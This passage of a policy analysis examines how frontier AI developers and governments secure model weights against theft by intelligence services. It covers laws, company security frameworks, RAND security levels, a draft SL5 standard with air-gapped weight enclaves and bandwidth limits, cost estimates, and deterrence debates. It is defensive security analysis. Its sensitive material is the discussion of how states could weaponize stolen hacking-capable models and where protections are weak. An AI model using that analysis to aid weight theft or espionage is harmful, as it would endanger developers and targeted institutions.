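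The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The rule's license requirement would not have stopped spies, because they don't apply for licenses, but its security conditions for storing controlled weights in foreign data centers would have made some copies harder to steal. The government can still restrict particular models. In June 2026 it limited who could use Anthropic's two most advanced models, but that order did not directly protect their weights.

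California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A foreign intelligence service is an external party, so the requirement covers theft by states in principle. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company can comply by describing modest measures and following them.

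The Californian law's definitions fit state weaponization poorly. It counts the theft of weights as a reportable safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft for espionage that hurts no one would not qualify. The law also defines catastrophic risk partly in terms of cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a state's hackers choose the targets and approve each attack, as in the 2025 campaign against about 30 organizations, a developer could argue that the definition doesn't apply.

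New York's legislature passed a bill with a broader definition in June 2025, which would have covered any theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

In the annual defense law signed in December 2025, Congress directed the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI that the military buys. The law covers trained weights and includes theft among the risks. It could eventually raise standards at companies that sell to the armed forces, but it doesn't apply to developers with no military contracts.

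The bill that refers to the problem most directly is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing program at the Department of Energy to gather data on dangers such as loss of control and "weaponization by adversaries", a phrase that could cover an adversary that misuses an account as well as one that steals a copy of the model. Developers of the largest models would have to take part before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would not set a security standard for weights, and it lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

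### Attackers and goals compared

The company policies give the strongest protection against theft to models that automate AI research. For models that can hack, Google DeepMind assigns SL2, OpenAI calls for security but doesn't specify the level, and Anthropic's policy table has no row.

| Document | Capability | Attacker in scope | Goal served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Helps people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction | Non-state groups; states only if their attacks are untargeted | Preventing non-state misuse |
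| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Uplifts moderately resourced state weapons programs | Not yet specified; ASL-4 expected | Preventing state weaponization |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Helps make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams | Preventing non-state misuse |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Replaces experts in new chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced actors | Non-state misuse and, by implication, state weaponization |
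| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Automates research, including weapons development | Users backed by top-tier states | Preventing state weaponization; also denies a lead |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | High level in biology and chemistry | Not specified for theft | Preventing non-state misuse |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Critical level in hacking | Not specified for theft | Unclear; "unilateral actors" could include states |
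| Google DeepMind (2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Opportunistic professionals (SL2) | Preventing non-state misuse |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Full automation of AI research | Intelligence services' standard operations (SL4) | Closest to denying a lead |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Any covered model better than the open-weight ones | Non-state attackers, insiders and others the developer expects | Non-state misuse; state weaponization if the developer includes states |
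| US export rule (2025, dropped) | Closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Unlicensed foreign recipients | Preventing state weaponization; also denies a lead |
| California's law (in force 2026) | Any frontier model of a large developer | Any internal or external party | Not specific to one goal |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | The largest models | Adversaries, however they get access | Measuring the risk of state weaponization, among others |

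## Which capabilities warrant protection against intelligence services

RAND's security levels describe what it takes to stop a given attacker, but not which models need that protection. In its follow-up on research know-how, RAND leaves each organization to decide by weighing costs and benefits. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level, similarly applies to "covered models", which are models that pass capability thresholds a company sets for itself. A company that wants to prevent state weaponization therefore has to work out those thresholds.

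### Six steps from a capability to a security level

1. Name a state and what it would do with the copy. North Korea robbing banks and China reading foreign ministries' mail are different cases with different answers.
2. Ask what limits that use today and whether the model removes the limit.
3. Compare the model with the best alternative, which determines the added harm of a theft.
4. Check that the state has the chips, operators and tools to use a copy.
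5. Set the level. A model that passes the earlier steps for at least one state needs SL4, the lowest level designed to stop intelligence services. It needs SL5 if one of the most capable states would probably make the theft a top-priority operation.
6. Ask whether preventing non-state misuse or denying a lead already demands that level. If so, state weaponization adds a reason but no extra work.

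In September 2026, China could have used a stolen copy of GPT-6 Astra for large-scale espionage. China had more targets than skilled hackers, and Astra could do much of a skilled hacker's work. No open-weight model came close, and China had enough chips to run thousands of agents. Astra therefore needed at least SL4. The case for SL5 was weaker, because China's best hackers could already get into hardened systems and a stolen copy would mainly have let them attack more of these systems. Preventing non-state misuse would have required SL3, so state weaponization raised the requirement by one level.

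### Seven capabilities

The levels in this table are judgements that no company or government has adopted as rules, and someone who weighs the evidence differently could move a row up or down a level. The table omits the fourth step because it rules out very little. Most of these uses need between one and a few hundred servers, and only AI research on the scale of a leading company needs so many chips that almost no state could obtain them.

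| Capability | State that would gain most | Does the model remove the main limit? | Is it better than the best alternative? | Level for the other two goals | Level with state weaponization added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help for novices with known biological agents | One starting a program without specialists | Only in part; hands-on skill and materials remain | Somewhat; open-weight models may already give some of this help | SL3 | SL3 |
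| Design of novel biological agents | One with trained scientists but no leading specialists | Yes, if the model can replace those specialists | Yes, once a model reaches this ability | SL3 | SL4 |
| Autonomous discovery and use of zero-days | Any with more targets than hackers | Yes for breaking in, not for staying hidden | Yes, until open-weight models catch up | SL3 | SL4 |
| Weapons engineering | A sanctioned state short of engineers | Yes for software, not for factories or testing | Yes in drone tests, but the best model there is on public sale | SL3 | SL3 now; SL4 for a model that can do a whole design bureau's work |
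| Sifting of bulk intelligence data | One that already holds large secret files | Yes, analysts' time | Unknown; the nearest public tests show a modest gap | SL2 | SL2 now; SL4 if tests show a large gap |
| Persuasion | Any that runs covert campaigns | No; the campaign still needs an audience | Barely | SL2 | SL2 |
| Automated AI research | China, which has the most chips among likely thieves | Partly; chips still limit the gain | Yes | SL5 | SL5 |

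The goal of preventing state weaponization makes the most difference to the security needed for zero-day capabilities. SL3 would be enough for the other two goals, so the case for protecting these capabilities against intelligence services rests almost entirely on what those services would do with the model. Company policies are also weakest in this area.

For models that could help create novel biological agents, adding state weaponization as a security goal mostly changes the reasons for protection. Few terrorist groups could assemble the well-funded scientific team that would benefit from such a model, so SL3 might be enough if states were not a concern. Anthropic already recommends roughly SL4 to the industry, and a company that followed this recommendation would not need to do more.

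Three rows stay the same because a state weapons program isn't staffed by novices, persuasion is limited by audience size, and automated AI research already needs the highest level to deny a rival a lead. Thiergart and colleagues name a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5.

### How the open-weight lag affects the levels

The zero-day, weapons engineering and intelligence rows depend on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. If open-weight models were only a couple of months behind, as Banerjee supposes, SL4 would be hard to justify for hacking capabilities alone. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, the lag would grow, and a stolen frontier model would be more valuable to Russia, Iran and North Korea.

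The lag matters much less for novel biological agents, because a state that designs one with a stolen model still has it after everyone else's models catch up.

A limited lag also means no hacking model needs SL4 forever. If a developer finishes a new leading model every three months and each needs protection for ten months (four months of internal use plus a six-month lag), it will have three or four models to protect at any time. It needs a permanent secure facility, but it can move older models out as free ones overtake them.

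The choice of goal also affects when a company needs this protection. Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking by September 2026. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successors without human intervention (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A company that waits for automated research before defending against states would therefore be late in protecting its models' hacking capabilities, though nobody knows by how many months.

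### What protection against states costs

The draft SL5 standard is the most concrete public description of what protection against intelligence services would require. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 whose technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from leading AI companies. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they started with the measures that take longest to prepare.

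Under the draft, a company would develop and run its covered models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would be kept in smaller areas within that network, called Weight Enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run. Each enclave would have to fit inside one facility and physically limit how fast data can leave.

The speed limit works because weights are much larger than the text a model writes. At about four bytes per token, 3,000 agents writing 20 tokens a second produce 240 kilobytes a second. A connection limited to that speed could carry all of their work, but a thief who took over the whole connection would need 48 days to copy out a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter.

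The same limit would hinder the company's own research. Some companies train a model across several data centers that constantly exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible. The best workaround they suggest, synchronizing the sites once a day, is speculative. Researchers would also have to wait for tests and signatures before running new code next to the weights.

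Other measures need years of preparation:

- The buildings would follow parts of the US government's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals.
- AI chips would need to protect the weights even from the computer that hosts them. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the host's processor for part of this, and that chipmakers' security claims excluded physical attacks.
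- Staff with the most sensitive access would go through interviews, close monitoring and restrictions after they leave. The task force doesn't know whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

The largest published cost estimate comes from Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 study. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to require tens of billions of dollars and probably government support. The estimate includes the ordinary cost of a large data center, so security alone may add much less.

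An example with invented numbers suggests when that expense is worthwhile. Suppose a facility costs a company an extra $30 billion and cuts each leading model's chance of being stolen from 20 percent to 5 percent. Suppose also that thieves use half of the stolen models for attacks, causing $10 billion of extra damage per model used, about as much as NotPetya. The facility then prevents 0.15 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $750 million, of expected damage per model, so it would have to protect 40 models to pay for itself. If other measures achieved the same reduction for $1 billion, two models would be enough. This is one reason to choose SL4 over SL5 for hacking capability alone, and to base the case for SL5 on automated research or on several dangerous capabilities together.

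SL5 would also keep most defenders from using a hacking model to find flaws in their own software, because a model confined to a disconnected network can't serve customers.

It is harder to judge how much security work slows development. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights, according to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and said American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is between 12 and 23 percent of such a lead. But research at Anthropic continued during the delay, and Lifland estimates that it sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is roughly right, a company can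 spend weeks on security at one stage of development without losing weeks of overall progress. Permanent restrictions on daily research would slow progress more than a delay of this kind.

### Preparing without switching SL5 on

Nevo proposes developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later whether to deploy them. A government could start with small secure facilities that only run models, which are easier to build than facilities that train them. In an emergency, a model whose importance became clear only after training could be moved into one. This approach suits hacking capabilities because a developer may not know how good a model is at finding zero-days until it tests the finished version.

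The plan depends on how quickly a company can switch to stronger protection. The SL5 Task Force aims for a switch that takes six months from the decision. Open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, so if a company decides only after testing a finished model, much of the period in which theft would matter could be over before the protection is ready. To protect hacking capabilities in time, a company would have to decide before training, based on what it expects the model to be able to do.

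### Plans that stop at SL3 or SL4

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, criticized the main developers' 2025 policies for planning only SL3 or SL4 security for powerful AI. His central case is a model that makes a company's employees work ten times as fast. He estimates that this would speed up AI progress only about threefold, since computing power matters more than labor. But if a rival could steal the model immediately, the company that developed it could not put much effort into safety without falling behind.

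Stein-Perlman does not expect companies to fix this alone. SL5 would slow the first company to adopt it, and competitors could not easily verify that it had done so. He therefore asks companies to state what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fall short of it. He also finds it dubious that Anthropic's 2025 standard excludes many insiders, because an outsider can often hack an insider's account.

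This criticism is mainly about keeping a lead and using it for safety. Stein-Perlman thought that strong security was not yet necessary and that OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking sounded very high. Astra has since crossed that threshold, so the goal of preventing state weaponization already requires SL4.

Anthropic's 2026 policy separately lists what the whole industry should do, which is part of what Stein-Perlman asked for, but the highest security level it recommends is still roughly SL4. Anthropic responds to the criticism that it does too little by saying that one company can't solve the problem alone.

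That argument partly applies to theft too. If two companies have equally good hacking models, a state can steal the one with weaker protection. A developer that ignores the other company's model when judging the state's best alternative will overestimate the benefit of its own security.

Suppose a state tries to steal from both companies, with an independent 20 percent chance of success against each. Its chance of getting at least one model is 36 percent. If one company improves its security and cuts its own risk to 5 percent, that chance falls to 24 percent. If both do, it falls to just under 10 percent. In this example, one company acting alone achieves less than half the reduction that the two achieve together. If the state can make only one attempt and knows which company is weaker, one company's improvement doesn't reduce the risk at all, because the state will target the other.

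The argument is weaker when one company is clearly ahead. During the months when Astra could do things that no competitor's model could, a state had no equally good target elsewhere. Improving security is also less drastic than stopping development, and Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can accept some delay without waiting for others.

Anthropic wants legislation to cover the rest. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* names well-resourced state actors as a threat and proposes that developers secure their whole development environment, share details with a designated agency on request, and test their defenses regularly.

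Nevo gives a reason for public involvement that applies particularly well to state weaponization. A company loses revenue if a competitor copies its model, but it bears only a fraction of the harm if a foreign service uses a stolen copy against hospitals or ministries, so its commercial incentive to prevent that harm is too weak. Gekker and colleagues also call for public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially.

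### Deterring rivals instead of keeping them out

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes dealing with rival powers mainly through deterrence and aiming information security at rogue actors. It calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that thinks a rival is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would threaten to sabotage the project. The state's responses would escalate from spying to cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers. Stealing weights is one of the milder responses, and perfect protection against theft would rule it out.

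In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against several critics. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state gains little by giving in, since stopping its program leaves it about as badly off as losing the program to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still slow a project and steer it toward less dangerous methods. They also warn against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation.

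Even if MAIM deters states from building superintelligence, it doesn't deter them from using a stolen copy of a current model to read another government's mail. To deter that with threats, the victim would have to discover the operation and identify the attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM, by contrast, doesn't depend on attribution, because the sabotage is meant to stop a visible project before it succeeds.

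Ordinary deterrence protects against some of the worst uses of a stolen model. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, even though Washington has never said exactly what would trigger retaliation. But the threat of retaliation has not stopped Chinese espionage or North Korean theft. Deterrence is weakest where a stolen hacking model would be most useful, in operations that states already carry out without much fear of punishment.

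The national strategy that Gekker and colleagues' specialists ranked first aims instead to deter the theft or sabotage itself, which is closer to the problem of state weaponization. Some thefts may go undiscovered for years, so deterrence works better alongside strong security than in place of it. Monitoring that detects thefts also makes the threat of punishment more credible.

### Whether state-proof security is possible

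Hendrycks and colleagues, like some experts RAND consulted, doubt that any security can stop the most capable states. The unsolved problems in the SL5 draft give this doubt some support, since Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether even encrypted links between distant facilities can withstand such an attacker. A practical objection is that companies will say they want this level of protection, refuse the isolation it requires and adopt something weaker under the same name.

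But preventing weaponization doesn't require keeping a model secret forever. If open-weight models will match a hacking model in six months, security that delays a theft by four months removes two-thirds of the added harm, assuming the harm is spread evenly over that period. RAND describes top-priority operations as having several years to work, but a spy may have entered the developer's network long before the model existed. In that case, most of those years have already passed when training ends. The developer therefore has to search for existing intruders before training such a model, as well as keep new ones out.

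The objection is much stronger for a model that would help design a new biological weapon, because a late theft could still do great harm. It is also stronger for a model that automates research, because the thief could use the copy to build something better.

A developer that accepts the pessimists' view can still reduce the damage. It can delete versions it no longer needs, avoid extra training that makes a model better at attacks, and give defenders access to the model before release.

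### Whether strong security eases or worsens a race

Stein-Perlman thinks strong security lets the leading developer be careful, because a company whose best model can't be stolen can slow down without immediately losing its lead. How long it can slow down depends on the length of that lead. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. On that view, secure weights might help during negotiations but could not replace them.

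Others fear that security would make rivals more desperate. A government that can't see how far its rival has progressed may assume the worst and speed up. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a heavily protected and opaque race would invite panic, and that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting their development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on threats of ballistic attack and would be dangerously unstable.

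Both sides mainly discuss models that could quickly lead to superintelligence. Their disagreement matters for the automated research row but much less for hacking, because keeping Astra's weights secret doesn't threaten Russia's or China's survival.

Governments can also learn what a model does without having a copy. China and Russia can learn a good deal about Astra's capabilities from AISI's published tests. Inspections or outside evaluators could provide similar information about unreleased models, although a rival would need some assurance that it was seeing the developer's best one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports giving evaluators access similar to employees' and wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety.

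Thiergart and colleagues note that a facility's building standards depend on whether the company wants to stop only theft or sabotage as well. A government worried about provoking rivals could therefore guard its companies' weights closely without trying to make their data centers invulnerable. Protection against theft and protection against sabotage can't be fully separated, though, because cutting a network off from outside connections to prevent theft also makes remote sabotage harder.

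Anthropic makes an exception for developers bound by a credible common safety regime, who need not guard their weights against each other. If the main rivals joined such a regime, each could prepare for weaker attackers and might need only SL4 instead of SL5.

That exception makes sense if the concern is a competitor that builds dangerous AI carelessly. It covers state weaponization only if the regime also binds intelligence services. A Chinese developer could follow every safety rule and still have to hand a stolen American model to its government, which could use it for espionage. An agreement that made SL4 unnecessary for models capable of hacking would have to restrict what governments do with them, and other governments would have trouble verifying compliance. Developers would still have reason to guard the weights against any state outside the agreement, such as North Korea.
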